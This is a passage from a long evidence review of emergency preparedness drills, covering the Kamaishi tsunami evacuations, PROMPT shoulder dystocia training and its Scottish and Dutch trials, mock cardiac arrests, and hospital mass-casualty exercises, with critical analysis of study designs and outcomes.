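The pupils and the people in the centre lived in the same district and faced the same wave, and both groups had practised going to a place that flooded. One important difference was that the pupils' refuge, Gozaisho-no-sato, was on a road that continued uphill. They reached it about 15 minutes before the water did, so they could move on to higher ground. People in the centre could not do the same once the water arrived, because the only way up to the main roof was a ladder. According to Kamaishi City, prefectural guidelines had recommended in 2004 that tsunami refuges be places from which people could move on to higher ground.

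Okawa did much worse than the Kamaishi schools even though its staff had about 15 minutes longer, a hill next to the schoolyard and a forecast of a six-metre tsunami, twice the height forecast for Kamaishi. Most pupils in both cities were still with their teachers at that time of day, which helped. But the 1896 tsunami had killed about 60% of Kamaishi's people, by Alalouf-Hall's account, while the district around Okawa had no record of tsunami damage. Okawa's teachers would have had to overrule neighbours who were sure they were safe. Kamaishi's teachers had much less reason to doubt the danger, even without Katada's teaching.

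The Okawa committee noted that the tsunami hit many schools but only Okawa lost so many children. Most schools therefore kept their pupils alive, and few of them can have had a programme like Kamaishi's. Alalouf-Hall gives figures for two nearby municipalities, Otsuchi and Rikuzentakata. In the table, the number of Kamaishi pupils comes from Katada because Alalouf-Hall's figure of 1,297 primary pupils looks like a misprint of 1,927.

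| Municipality | Share of all residents who died | Share of pupils who died | Pupils' risk relative to all residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamaishi | 2.7% | 0.17% (5 of 2,931) | About 1/16 |
| Otsuchi | 9.1% | 0.41% (5 of 1,218) | About 1/22 |
| Rikuzentakata | 8.4% | 1.0% (19 of 1,878) | About 1/8 |

Pupils were much safer than other residents in all three places, and by this measure Otsuchi did slightly better than Kamaishi. That difference means little, since two more deaths among Otsuchi's pupils would have removed it. Schools in the other towns may also have held good drills. But the figures don't show a special benefit from Kamaishi's programme, and its 99.8% survival rate is less remarkable when 99.6% of pupils in the neighbouring town survived a much deadlier flood.

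The rise from fewer than 10% of pupils evacuating in 2006 to nearly all of those in danger in 2011 is weaker evidence for the programme than it looks, because the two earthquakes were so different. The 2006 earthquake struck off the Kuril Islands, far to the north, while the one in 2011 knocked everything in the staff room to the floor. Pupils and teachers at Kamaishi East said they knew at once it was no ordinary earthquake, and many untrained people would also have run. Katada designed the programme and is also the main source for its success, though he has been frank about its failures, including the death of the girl who stayed to help her neighbour.

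None of these accounts compares residents who had attended drills with neighbours who had not, which would be the most useful test. Even that comparison would understate the benefit of drills if adults who had never attended one survived because children who had attended drills prompted them to leave. Highlighting Japan reports that many survivors in Kamaishi began to evacuate after seeing the junior high school pupils run past, shouting at everyone to leave. One older man was relying on the breakwater until his grandchild's cries persuaded him to go.

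## Obstetric and cardiac arrest drills with patient outcomes

Unlike tsunamis, some medical emergencies happen often enough in the same hospital that researchers can compare injury counts from before and after a drill programme starts. Studies of these drills can therefore measure outcomes at Kirkpatrick's results level, which studies of disaster exercises almost never do.

Much of this research concerns two emergencies, shoulder dystocia and cardiac arrest. In shoulder dystocia, a baby's head emerges but one shoulder sticks behind the mother's pubic bone. The Royal Women's Hospital in Melbourne had 129 cases in 2023, about one every three days, according to *Shoulder dystocia* (Gebrehiwot and Unterscheider, 2024). American hospitals have about 200,000 cardiac and respiratory arrests a year, and 18% to 20% of patients survive, according to *The Effect of Mock Code Blue Simulations* (Ngo,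 Vu and colleagues, 2020).

Obstetric emergencies and cardiac arrests are much smaller than disasters, involving one patient and a handful of staff in a building where those staff work every day. They are a good test of whether practice makes a team better at a known task, but a poor test of whether it helps police and fire services talk to each other.

### What the Bristol staff practised

Once the head is out, the baby may be short of oxygen and staff have only a few minutes to deliver the body. Pulling on the head is the obvious response, but doing it hard can damage the brachial plexus, the network of nerves that runs from the neck to the arm. Some babies recover within months, but others never regain full use of the arm.

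*Ochsner Obstetrics and Gynecology Simulation Program* lists the manoeuvres that training encourages for freeing a baby's stuck shoulder with less force. Staff call for help, then try McRoberts' position (bending the mother's thighs back towards her abdomen) and press just above the pubic bone. If that fails, they reach inside to turn the baby's shoulders or bring out the rear arm first. A midwife who attends 50 births a year would need these manoeuvres about once a year.

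Southmead Hospital in Bristol, England, started a one-day course on emergencies in labour in 2000 and made it compulsory for all maternity staff. It included a 30-minute practical session on shoulder dystocia, when the baby's shoulder gets stuck. The course grew into PROMPT (Practical Obstetric Multi-Professional Training), which now has 14 modules and has been adopted by hospitals in several countries. Midwives, obstetricians, anaesthetists and support staff train together, normally in their own unit. *How to be a very safe maternity unit* (Liberati, Tarrant and colleagues, 2019) reports that Southmead requires everyone to attend every year and releases staff from clinical work so that 95% do. Each person therefore gets about half an hour of shoulder dystocia practice a year.

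### Injuries before, after and twelve years on

*Improving neonatal outcome through practical shoulder dystocia training* (Draycott, Crofts and colleagues, 2008) compared results from the four years before the course with four years after it. *Prevention of brachial plexus injury* (Crofts, Lenguerrand and colleagues, 2016) added a third period, 2009 to 2012. The table combines their results with the number of births in the last period, which comes from *Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)* (Papageorgiou, Brodowski and colleagues, 2025), a review by a German group that runs the course in Hanover. The last column is calculated from the others.

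| Period | Births | Recorded shoulder dystocias | Staff used a recognised manoeuvre | Brachial plexus injuries | Injuries per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–99, before training | 15,908 | 324 (2.0%) | 46% | 24 (7.4% of dystocias) | 1.51 |
| 2001–04, early training | 13,117 | 262 (2.0%) | 92% | 6 (2.3%) | 0.46 |
| 2009–12, late training | 17,073 | 562 (3.3%) | 99.8% | 7 (1.2%) | 0.41 |

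Before the course, staff used no recognised manoeuvre in more than half of shoulder dystocia cases. Afterwards, their use of McRoberts' position rose from 29% to 87% of cases, and the share of notes describing excessive pulling fell from 17% to 9%. In the last period studied, no baby had a nerve injury that lasted more than a year.

The improvement between the second and third periods is mostly due to changes in recording. Injuries nearly halved again as a share of dystocias, but staff were recording far more dystocias by then, probably including mild ones that nobody would have written down in 1996. Adding mild cases lowers the share without preventing any injuries. The injury rate per 1,000 births hardly changed after 2004. Almost all the gain came within the first few years, and the hospital then maintained it for a decade, which is impressive because many of the staff must have changed.

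Draycott and colleagues' 2008 results imply that trained staff had to manage about 15 shoulder dystocias to prevent one injury. Thirty of 324 babies (9.3%) were injured at birth before the training and six of 262 (2.3%) afterwards. The risk fell by 7.0 percentage points, and 1 ÷ 0.070 is a little over 14, which rounds up to 15. Because there were so few injuries, the true number of cases per injury prevented could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 30. The paper counted every injury at birth, including broken bones, but some later reviews quote its percentages as if they covered nerve damage alone.

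Most births involve no dystocia, so preventing one injury takes many more births than dystocias. Injuries fell from 1.89 to 0.46 per 1,000 births, or one fewer per 700 births. At Southmead's volume of about 3,300 eligible births a year, the course would have prevented between four and five injuries a year. These estimates are correct only if the training caused the whole fall. If half of the fall had some other cause, preventing one injury would take about 29 dystocias, or 1,400 births.

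Training may not be the only cause of the improvement. 2 Minute Medicine's *Improved shoulder dystocia management and outcomes after training* points out that the researchers relied on staff's written notes and that the hospital did more caesareans after training began. Relying on notes mostly affects the findings on manoeuvres, because trained staff may record what they do more carefully as well as doing more. It matters less for injuries, since a baby who can't move an arm is hard to overlook. The extra caesareans could have removed some of the most difficult births, but dystocia was equally common in 1996–99 and 2001–04, so they are unlikely to explain why the injury rate fell by more than two-thirds between those periods.

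The strongest evidence for the programme is that staff practised certain movements, then used them on real patients, and the injury those movements are meant to prevent then became rarer. No other exercise covered so far has evidence for all three steps.

Southmead reported other gains. Papageorgiou and colleagues cite a fall from 0.87% to 0.44% in the share of babies with a low Apgar score five minutes after birth. Staff give this mark out of ten for a newborn's breathing, heartbeat, colour and responses. When the umbilical cord slipped out ahead of the baby, the time from diagnosis to delivery fell from 25 to 14 minutes, though there were only 34 such births before training and 28 after it.

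The review also reports a more than 200-fold financial return for Southmead, but this figure is much less certain. The course cost about €149,000 a year, nearly all of it staff time. Of the €32.5 million in claimed annual savings, €25 million comes from fewer babies with brain damage caused by lack of oxygen. The number of such babies fell from 23 in 8,430 births to 15 in 11,030, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03). But moderate and severe cases presumably account for most of that €25 million, and their fall from 16 to 11 could well be due to chance.

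### Before-and-after studies elsewhere

Other hospitals that trained for shoulder dystocia have mostly reported fewer injuries. In *Effects of shoulder dystocia training on the incidence of brachial plexus injury*, nerve injuries fell from 30% to 10.7% of dystocias after the training. The mothers were also lighter and the babies smaller in the later period, which makes birth easier, but the drop in injuries remained after a statistical adjustment.

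*Impact of simulation training on the management of shoulder dystocia*, a study from Helsinki, shows how much the recording of cases can distort such percentages. It covers 2010 to 2019, with regular simulations from 2015. According to MDedge, permanent nerve injury fell from 43.5% of dystocias to 6.0%. Poor care can't plausibly explain the 43.5%, since the figure for all nerve injuries, permanent or not, was 7.4% in Bristol before staff were trained. Before the training, Helsinki staff must have been recording a dystocia mainly when something had already gone wrong.

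Hanover's own results are weak evidence for the "substantially reduced adverse outcomes" that Papageorgiou and colleagues say they show. *Impact of Introducing PROMPT on Permanent Brachial Plexus Injury* (2024) reports seven nerve injuries in 48 dystocias before training and one in 23 afterwards, a difference that chance could easily produce. Oxygen deprivation was more common after training, affecting four of 23 babies compared with three of 48 before, though that could also be chance.

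*Impact of Structured Shoulder Dystocia Training on Rates of Neonatal Injuries* (Saylor, Dria and colleagues, 2026), presented at a conference in February 2026, provides a newer example from a Texas hospital. It reports that births with both dystocia and injury fell from 0.45% to 0.18% of all deliveries (p = 0.097). The hospital had begun the training because its newborn intensive care unit noticed that injuries were rising. An alarming rise is usually partly due to chance, so the rate would probably have fallen somewhat without training, an effect called regression to the mean. The same effect occurs in any hospital or city that starts drilling just after a bad year.

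### The Scottish trial

By the 2010s, most of the evidence for PROMPT came from hospitals that had chosen to adopt it. *THISTLE*, a protocol published in 2017, described a trial to test the programme "in settings other than enthusiastic early adopter single-centres". The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every hospital eventually receives the training, but at a randomly assigned time. Twelve large Scottish maternity units took part in three groups of four, which were to start six months apart. Each unit sent four staff on a two-day course for trainers, and they then trained their colleagues. Units still waiting for the training served as the comparison.

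The main outcome was the share of babies born at term with an Apgar score below seven at five minutes. In the results, published in 2020 and reported by Papageorgiou and colleagues, 1,291 babies among 87,204 births had a low score. The share rose from 1.32% before the training to 1.59% after it, so the review lists the trial under "worsened outcomes". That label is misleading because the trained births in a stepped-wedge trial come later than the untrained ones, so anything that worsens nationally over the same years will look like harm from the training. After the researchers adjusted for time, the odds of a low score were 21% lower with training (odds ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.63 to 1.01), which falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

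That estimate assumes that the units started on schedule, but some started early, others late, and two never ran the programme. When the researchers used the real starting dates, the odds ratio was 1.01 (0.84 to 1.22), or no effect. The first analysis counts some untrained births as trained, which would normally hide a benefit, yet it gives the more favourable result. The second correctly identifies who had training, but the units partly chose their own dates, so randomisation no longer protects the comparison. The University of Aberdeen's *THISTLE* page concludes that PROMPT "as implemented, had no impact" on low scores, and it lists a follow-up to five years as still under way.

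Both analyses exclude an effect as large as the one at Southmead in Bristol, where low scores halved. That is equivalent to an odds ratio of about 0.51, well outside both intervals.

### The Dutch trials

In *Simulation-based team training for multi-professional obstetric care teams to improve patient outcome* (2017), Fransen, van de Ven and colleagues randomly assigned 24 Dutch obstetric units to one day of training at a simulation centre or to no training. The units looked after 28,657 women. The 12 trained units sent 471 staff, about 39 each.

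The day concentrated on teamwork, using crew resource management, a method airlines developed to improve cockpit communication. A simulation study described by Papageorgiou and colleagues gave some reason to expect this to work. In the study, 19 teams of six treated an actor simulating eclampsia, a dangerous type of fit in pregnancy. Members of the teams that gave the right drug fastest announced the emergency earlier and repeated instructions back to each other more often. These teams did not have more knowledge, better manual skills or better attitudes to safety.

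The trial's main outcome combined five complications: a low Apgar score, severe bleeding after birth, injury from shoulder dystocia, eclampsia, and brain damage from lack of oxygen. Over the following year, the combined rate was the same in both groups (odds ratio 1.0, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.3). Injury from shoulder dystocia was half as common in the trained units (0.50, from 0.25 to 0.99), but drastic treatment for severe bleeding (a large blood transfusion, blocking an artery or removing the womb) was more than twice as common (2.2, from 1.2 to 3.9).

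The fall in dystocia injuries barely reaches significance, and with five independent complications there would be a 23% chance of at least one such result by luck. The finding would count for little on its own, but it deserves more weight because the same injury also fell at Southmead in Bristol.

The bleeding result is harder to judge. In a later cost analysis, the Dutch team argued that the increase occurred because the training encouraged staff to treat bleeding more actively, not because women's health was worse, and they left severe bleeding out of their measure of harm. They may be right, since prompt transfusion saves lives. But an unnecessary hysterectomy is a serious harm, and the trial can't show how many of the hysterectomies were necessary. The team also reclassified this unfavourable result after seeing it, which is reason for some suspicion.

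The claim that three refresher sessions would prevent about 11 bad outcomes per 1,000 births comes from a model in the same analysis. The model assumed that the benefit of training fades after about three months. The Dutch trial compared one day of training with none and did not test refreshers, although Papageorgiou and colleagues say that it "demonstrated" this benefit.

*Effect of a cluster randomised team training intervention* (Romijn, Ravelli and colleagues, 2019) reports a second Dutch trial, in which teamwork training and a standard format for passing on information also had no effect on complications for mothers or babies. The trial used a stepped-wedge design in five hospitals and analysed records of 8,123 women whose midwives had referred them to hospital during childbirth. A 2019 Cochrane review, summarised by Papageorgiou and colleagues, covered 11 randomised trials of interactive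 training for emergencies in hospital, with more than 300,000 patients. It found low-certainty evidence that such training may make little or no difference to survival.

### Why the trials found less than Bristol did

The programme's supporters mainly blame weak uptake. Some Scottish units left out central parts of the course, and several of these omitted the shoulder dystocia session. The researchers could not measure what share of staff had trained, but thought it unlikely that any unit had reached 90% to 95% within a year, as Southmead does. In an earlier roll-out in the Australian state of Victoria, only about half the staff trained, and the rate of low five-minute Apgar scores did not change there either.

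Collins (2021), in *Understanding the Implementation of Obstetric Emergency Training*, followed four of the Scottish units to see why some implemented the training and others didn't. Staff struggled to get away from the ward to attend, the programme relied too heavily on goodwill, and some people were afraid of failing in front of colleagues. Smaller units started sooner and already had better attitudes to safety. Collins was a Bristol doctor whose supervisors included Tim Draycott, who led the 2008 study, but the obstacles she describes would be familiar to staff in any busy hospital.

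Weak uptake is a good explanation for the poor Scottish result, but it does little to defend the programme. A health minister who orders drills in 50 hospitals will get ordinary hospitals with ordinary staffing, so the minister should expect a result closer to Scotland's than Bristol's. Papageorgiou and colleagues conclude that PROMPT works if hospitals use authentic materials, train whole teams and repeat the course annually. This risks making the claim impossible to refute, because any failure can be blamed on a missing condition. One could test the explanation by checking whether units that trained more of their staff did better, but the Scottish data don't allow it. They do show that units with two years of training did no better than units with six months, which is mildly discouraging.

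Better care before the training is another possible reason. It fits the handling of shoulder dystocia much better than it fits the Apgar scores. Hanover's staff already used McRoberts' position in 77% of cases before they had any PROMPT training, compared with 29% in Bristol in the late 1990s, so the course could add less. But Scotland's rate of low Apgar scores before the training was 1.32%, worse than Southmead's had been at 0.87%. Scotland also had other courses in obstetric emergencies, including a national one, so the trial probably compared PROMPT with some training rather than none.

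The choice of outcome may matter most. Low Apgar scores have many causes that half an hour of practice on a mannequin will not affect, including infection, prematurity and long labours, and a baby with a damaged arm can still score well. Southmead prevented about 1.4 injuries per 1,000 births. The Scottish units could have matched that with hardly any visible change in their rate of low scores, which was 13 to 16 per 1,000. The Dutch composite has the same problem. If dystocia injuries made up a fifth of the complications it counted, halving them would cut the total by only a tenth, far too little for the trial to detect. Romijn and colleagues likewise asked for more sensitive measures in future studies. The trials are therefore good evidence that a short course doesn't make childbirth as a whole much safer, but weak evidence about whether practising one manoeuvre prevents the injury it is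 designed to avoid.

Training may also do little when something else is lacking. *Effects of emergency obstetric care training on maternal and perinatal outcomes*, the report of a South African trial, describes an earlier study that compared four sites with training and four without. Staff at the trained sites knew more and performed better in tests but were no better at recognising or treating complications in real patients. The researchers attributed this to staff turnover and an irregular supply of drugs.

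Southmead may be an unusual place. Liberati and colleagues observed the unit for 143 hours, interviewed 12 staff, and found much that a visiting trainer could not pass on to another hospital. Consultants listened to midwives, and whoever knew most about a problem took the lead. One senior doctor walked into an emergency, saw that the team was managing, and went to comfort the terrified father. Staff partly credited the training days for these habits, because people from different professions learned there what the others could do. But a unit with good habits is also more likely to create a training programme and keep it going for 20 years. Liberati and colleagues concluded that the programme and the unit had shaped each other. They cautioned against attributing Southmead's record to PROMPT alone, even though two of them lead PROMPT.

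These explanations can all be partly true. The before-and-after studies probably exaggerate the benefit, and the trials probably missed a real but narrow benefit. Frequent, compulsory practice of specific manoeuvres seems to reduce the injury those manoeuvres are meant to prevent, especially where staff did not already use them.

### Mock cardiac arrests

Many hospitals also hold mock arrests, often called mock codes. *Assessment of the Quality of Pediatric Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Kuzma, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical version, in which organisers set up a simulated patient in an empty bed and call the team on duty without warning. An observer scores the resuscitation, and the team then discusses it. A delay of minutes can affect survival after an arrest, so starting chest compressions and giving adrenaline sooner should save some patients.

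The best-known claim comes from Andreatta and colleagues, who reported in 2011 that after their hospital introduced mock arrests throughout the building, survival among children rose with the number held. *Improved Code Team Performance and Outcomes* (2024), a study from a children's cardiac unit, points out that they did not report where in the hospital the real arrests happened. More than 90% of children's arrests in hospital occur in intensive care, where staff are watching and equipment is at the bedside.

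The location of arrests can change overall survival, as an invented example shows. Suppose that half of the children who arrest in intensive care survive, compared with a fifth of those who arrest on ordinary wards. If 60% of arrests happen in intensive care, overall survival is 38%. If doctors then get better at spotting sick children and moving them there early, so that 90% of arrests happen in intensive care, survival rises to 47%, even if nobody gets better at resuscitation. The mock arrests would get credit for a gain that came from earlier detection and transfer.

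The cardiac unit avoided this problem by studying one place. After it began mock arrests in 2015, teams gave adrenaline sooner in both simulated and real arrests, and more children survived to leave hospital. As at Southmead, teams' behaviour and patients' outcomes improved together. But the study has no comparison unit, and the care of children with heart disease was presumably improving in other ways at the same time. According to the paper, earlier studies of simulation in children's hospitals had mixed results.

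In 2018, Josey and colleagues compared hospitals with each other and found higher survival in those that held mock arrests more actively. Such a comparison covers many more patients than a study of one unit, but, as with disaster exercises, the hospitals that drill most may also be the best staffed and managed. They may also be better at discussing with dying patients whether they want resuscitation. Patients who decline it are not counted in the arrest figures, which raises survival among the rest. Bias can also run the other way if managers order extra drills in hospitals where survival is poor. Researchers can adjust for hospital size and type of patient, but they rarely have data on how seriously a hospital takes its emergencies.

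Most of the other studies are small. *The Impact of Mock Code Simulation on the Resuscitation Practice* (2020) compares 13 children who had arrests before a programme at a teaching hospital with 19 who had them afterwards. Staff started resuscitation sooner after the programme, a credible and useful improvement, but the study is far too small to test survival. If four of the 13 had survived before the programme, at least 14 of the 19 would have had to survive afterwards for a standard test to show a difference. A 2024 study of training in newborn resuscitation, *Impact of in situ simulation training on quality of postnatal stabilization*, found no improvement in babies' outcomes. The median time to the first assisted breath was 27 seconds before training and 30 after it.

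Researchers keep using before-and-after studies to evaluate simulations. *GENESISS 2*, a 2022 review of workplace simulations, found 17 studies that aimed to improve clinical skills or treatment. Ten were before-and-after studies and two were randomised trials. In May 2026 Ismail and Kattan published another before-and-after study, *Evaluation of the Effect of Mock Code Simulations on Code Blue Outcomes*, which uses one year of records from a Saudi hospital.

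A large trial is feasible for cardiac arrest drills, though not for bombing drills. To detect a rise in survival from 20% to 25%, researchers would need about 1,100 patients in each group, together roughly 1% of a year's cardiac arrests in American hospitals. They would have to randomise whole hospitals, and because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar chances of survival, they would need several times as many patients. A few dozen hospitals could probably still finish the trial within a few years.

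## Studies that count exercises and measure performance

Researchers can judge maternity training by counting injured babies, but they seldom have a real emergency in which to judge disaster exercises. Most have compared hospitals that exercise different amounts, or one hospital before and after training, by scoring them in another exercise. This can show that practice makes an organisation better at exercises, but very few studies have tested whether it also improves the response to a real disaster.

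### Hospitals that exercised more often

Agboola, McCarthy and Biddinger (2013), in *Impact of Emergency Preparedness Exercise on Performance*, came closest to testing whether frequent exercising improves performance. They held a tabletop exercise on hazardous materials for hospitals across one American state, scored the hospitals with their own evaluation tool, and looked for hospital characteristics that predicted the scores.

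Hospitals that had done at least three exercises in the three years before the tabletop performed significantly better than the rest. Hospital size, teaching status, recent preparedness training and participants' years of preparedness work made no significant difference.

This pattern counts against the usual objection that well-funded hospitals both exercise more and perform better. If money explained the scores, large hospitals and teaching hospitals should probably have scored higher too, and if general enthusiasm for preparedness explained them, so should hospitals with more training. But size and teaching status are only rough measures of resources, and they don't reflect differences between individual staff. A small hospital may have one energetic emergency planner who accepts every invitation to an exercise and also answers most of the questions at the statewide one, which would explain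 both its high exercise count and its high score.

The absence of other differences is weaker evidence than it seems, because a statewide exercise can include only as many hospitals as the state has. If 60 hospitals took part and researchers split them evenly by size, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations between the halves. That is a large difference, so they could easily miss a moderate benefit from training. For the same reason, the result doesn't show that exercises work and classroom training doesn't.

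The main limitation of *Impact of Emergency Preparedness Exercise on Performance* is that it scored what people said they would do in a tabletop exercise. That exercise was about hazardous materials, as were the exercises the study counted. Someone who has sat through three such exercises knows what a facilitator tends to ask and what a good answer sounds like. They may also know things that would help in a real chemical leak, such as how to request antidotes, but the scores cannot separate the two kinds of knowledge. Agboola and colleagues wrote cautiously that more frequent participation "may result in improved overall response".

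Other evidence on frequency is thinner. In *What components of emergency preparedness exercises improve healthcare practitioners' emergency response learning?*, British health staff who had attended Emergo exercises believed that holding them regularly helped people learn. Their belief counts as a reaction, the lowest of Kirkpatrick's levels. *Practice, disaster preparation training needs, and associated factors in nursing staffs* surveyed nurses at referral hospitals in Ethiopia's Amhara region and found that hospital simulations were associated with better preparation. Only 18.6% of the nurses had been through drills, so the hospitals differed a good deal in how much they exercised. But the study measured how nurses prepared for a disaster, not how they responded to one. The studies of mock cardiac arrests do compare exercise frequency with real patients' survival, though in them, too,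 it is hard to separate the effect of drills from that of good management.

### Whether rated preparedness predicts performance

Inspectors often rate a hospital's plans, equipment and staffing instead of counting its exercises. If those ratings predicted how well the hospital coped with casualties, regulators could identify weak hospitals before a disaster.

Djalali, Carenzo and colleagues (2014) tried this at a hospital in Piedmont, Italy, in *Does Hospital Disaster Preparedness Predict Response Performance During a Full-scale Exercise?* Three experts rated the hospital's preparedness at 59% three days before a full-scale exercise. During the exercise, evaluators used nine indicators to score its command and control at 70%. Staff also sorted 61 casualties by urgency, correctly classifying 90% of the yellow group (urgent cases) and all of the green group (minor injuries).

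These figures cannot answer the question in the title because the researchers studied only one hospital. A correlation measures, from −1 to 1, how closely two quantities rise and fall together, and estimating one takes many pairs of scores. Researchers would need about 85 hospitals for an 80% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3, and about 30 for a strong correlation of 0.5. The gap between 59% and 70% also means little, because the two scores come from different scales.

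Djalali and colleagues called their work a pilot and asked for a study of a group of hospitals. Such a study would be expensive, because a full-scale exercise takes up many staff for most of a day and evaluators would have to score every hospital in the same way. It would still measure performance in an exercise rather than in a real disaster.

### What no-notice exercises reveal

Managers who know the date of an exercise can put experienced people on shift, clear some beds and check the radios beforehand, so a good score may reflect those preparations. Waxman, Chan and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing and Improving Hospital Mass-Casualty Preparedness*, describe the usual mass-casualty exercise as "highly choreographed" and argue that it gives little insight into what a hospital could do without warning. With funding from the US health department, they designed a no-notice exercise that any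 hospital can run and piloted it at nine hospitals.

The hospital agrees to a week for the exercise, but only one member of staff knows the day and hour. Four clinicians from outside the hospital arrive, and two go to the room where its command centre would meet. The other two walk into the emergency department through the public entrance, find whoever is in charge, and announce that a bomb has gone off nearby and many casualties are expected. The exercise runs for 75 minutes in real time. Every 15 minutes the visitors hand over a list of new patients with one-line descriptions of their injuries. Staff sort the patients by urgency and find a place elsewhere in the hospital for each serious case. No real patients are moved, and two people in the emergency department are enough to run the exercise.

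The score is the number of treatment spaces in the emergency department minus the number of seriously ill or injured patients who need them. Suppose a department has 40 spaces and 30 such patients when the exercise starts, so its score is 10. If 25 serious casualties arrive in the next half hour, the score falls to −15, meaning the department is 15 spaces short. If staff then find beds upstairs for 20 patients, the score rises to 5. A hospital that responds well keeps the score above zero for most of the 75 minutes.

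Staff get credit for a bed only if they name a location precise enough for a porter to take the patient there. This makes it hard for staff to pass by bluffing. In a tabletop exercise, a manager's claim that the hospital would clear its intensive care unit can go unchecked, but in the no-notice version the department keeps filling up on the assessors' screen until someone finds the beds.

Almost all the pilots exposed poor communication between the command centre and the emergency department. The command centre's staff seldom knew how many patients had arrived and were often slow to tell the emergency department when they had found beds. Emergency staff felt they were on their own and had little idea what the command centre's staff were deciding. The hospital's plan depended on communication between the two groups, much as the rescue at Manchester Arena had depended on calls from one police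 inspector.

Waxman and colleagues did not run a scheduled exercise in the same hospitals, so they could not show that one would have missed this fault. Conventional exercises do find communication problems. In *Learning From Simulating Mass Casualty Events*, Ledbury, Glasgow and Tallach (2022) reviewed 22 published simulations, nearly all live exercises, and found more lessons about communication than about any other theme except the use of resources. A no-notice exercise probably adds most by showing how bad the problem is with whichever staff are on duty and however many beds are full.

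A no-notice exercise can also catch faults that stay hidden when staff only pretend to do a task. Ledbury and colleagues give the example of staff who mime fetching the key to a cupboard or turning on the water in a decontamination tent. In a real event, they may find that nobody knows where the key is or how to turn on the water. Surprise alone doesn't prevent pretending. RAND, the research organisation that developed the no-notice exercise, also had to simplify its version by assuming that patients leave the emergency department the moment staff find them a bed.

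Hospital managers were understandably wary of unannounced exercises, which interrupt the care of real patients. Several hospitals declined to take part, and some that agreed were anxious beforehand. Refusals distort the results if the least prepared hospitals are the most likely to refuse. As a condition of the pilots, RAND agreed not to keep records of how individual hospitals performed. This probably helped with recruitment, but it also means nobody can check whether the hospitals that had exercised most did better in a surprise test.

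### Before and after a programme of exercises

Another approach is to follow one hospital as it trains, rather than compare several. In October 2023, after war broke out in Israel, thousands of displaced people arrived in Eilat, at the country's southern tip, and the city's population doubled. Its only hospital, Yoseftal, has 65 beds, and no other hospital is within 200 km. *Improving Mass Casualty Event Response* (Katz-Dana, Shiri and colleagues, 2025) describes a rapid programme to prepare Yoseftal for an attack.

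The health ministry first held a mass-casualty exercise at the hospital and had independent evaluators assess it. Visiting trainers then taught trauma skills for four days, ran six medium-sized simulations over the next four days, and finished with a simulated attack that sent 45 patients through the whole hospital. Eighty doctors and nurses took part. Afterwards the ministry held a second exercise.

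According to the ministry's report on the first exercise, team leaders did not communicate with the person running the response, the hospital had no forms for ordering blood products, and nobody opened the holding area for patients awaiting surgery or transfer. According to its report on the second, communication was effective, staff ordered and received blood, and the holding area worked. The simulations also showed that the hospital had no detailed protocol for massive blood transfusions and that relying on a single lift delayed evacuation by helicopter. The improvement plan included a transfusion protocol and another route to the helicopter.

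The evaluators came from outside the hospital, which strengthens the evidence. But Katz-Dana and colleagues had no comparison hospital and report no numerical scores, only summaries of what the evaluators wrote. The evaluators presumably knew that the hospital had just trained, which could have influenced their second report. Staff who expected an attack also had good reason to study the plan on their own. The second exercise took place a week after the last simulation according to the text, but the next day according to the timetable. Either way, it tested what people remembered after a week at most. The blood forms and the evacuation route should outlast those memories, so the case supports the tested plan mechanism better than it supports familiarity.

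In *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies*, researchers in Switzerland studied four hospital pharmacies that each went through two full-scale exercises at least four months apart. The scenarios were a major road accident and a terrorist attack, with about 50 casualties each. The pharmacies carried out 69% of the expected actions in the first exercise and 84% in the second. The average time to gather a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to 5.

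These are large gains for organisations that had only one exercise between the two measurements. Part of the reason is that three of the four pharmacies wrote their first disaster plan after exercise one, and the fourth improved its existing plan. A team that has agreed whom to call will gather faster. The study therefore shows what a first exercise can do for an organisation with no plan, but gives little evidence about what a fifth would do for one that has corrected its plan four times. If most of the benefit comes early, a comparison of hospitals that all exercise regularly will find little difference between them.

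An organisation can also improve and still be far from ready. For *What a Disaster?!* (2012), Bartley, Stella and Walsh tested staff at Geelong Hospital in Australia before and after an educational programme and a simulated disaster. Staff knew more afterwards, but their knowledge was still inadequate. The researchers work in the hospital's emergency department.

### How many studies reached a real emergency

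Several teams have reviewed the published studies for benefits. Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues (2017), in *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?*, covered all types of health emergency exercises. Their review came three years before Skryabina's study of the Manchester bombing. Waring, Moisi and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying what components of full-scale emergency exercises improve disaster response learning*, covered only full-scale exercises. Ratwatte and colleagues compared low-cost exercises such as Emergo with live ones. The table shows what each team reported about real emergencies.

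| Review | Studies | Exercises covered | Evidence from real responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skryabina and colleagues (2017) | 86 | All health emergency exercises | "Only a few" studies reported long-term effects on job practices and real responses |
| Ledbury and colleagues | 22 | Mass-casualty simulations in the workplace | None |
| Waring and colleagues | 31 | Full-scale exercises | None among the main benefits, which concern learning, confidence and stress |
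| Ratwatte and colleagues | 36 | Emergo-type exercises, functional exercises, drills and full-scale exercises | One study reported that responders used a revised plan in a real emergency |

Adding up the columns would probably count some studies more than once, because the reviewers searched similar databases for similar studies. The searches by Ledbury and colleagues and by Ratwatte and colleagues ended in 2019, before the Manchester study came out.

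In a 2017 review, Skryabina and colleagues found that participants know more after an exercise, feel more confident and better understand their own and their partners' roles. Organisations most often gain a list of gaps in their plans and a chance to share lessons. The reviewers concluded that it was unclear whether the improvements last or lead to a better response.

Waring and colleagues' findings are mostly about exercise design. People learn more when the problems require organisations to work together, when the exercise lasts long enough for participants to correct a mistake and try again, and when the debrief returns to the exercise's aims. Two exercises that meet these conditions could plausibly be more useful than six that don't, even though a count would rank the six higher.

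Ledbury and colleagues thought it "almost impossible" to quantify how far simulation helps in real incidents, because they are so unpredictable. They were somewhat reassured by debriefs that credit recent simulations, and by the close match between the lessons of simulations and those of real disasters. The match is good evidence that exercises find the right problems, but poor evidence that organisations then fix them. Only 13 of the 22 papers mentioned any action that the organisation had taken or would take. The reviewers concluded that many organisers treat the exercise as an end in itself.

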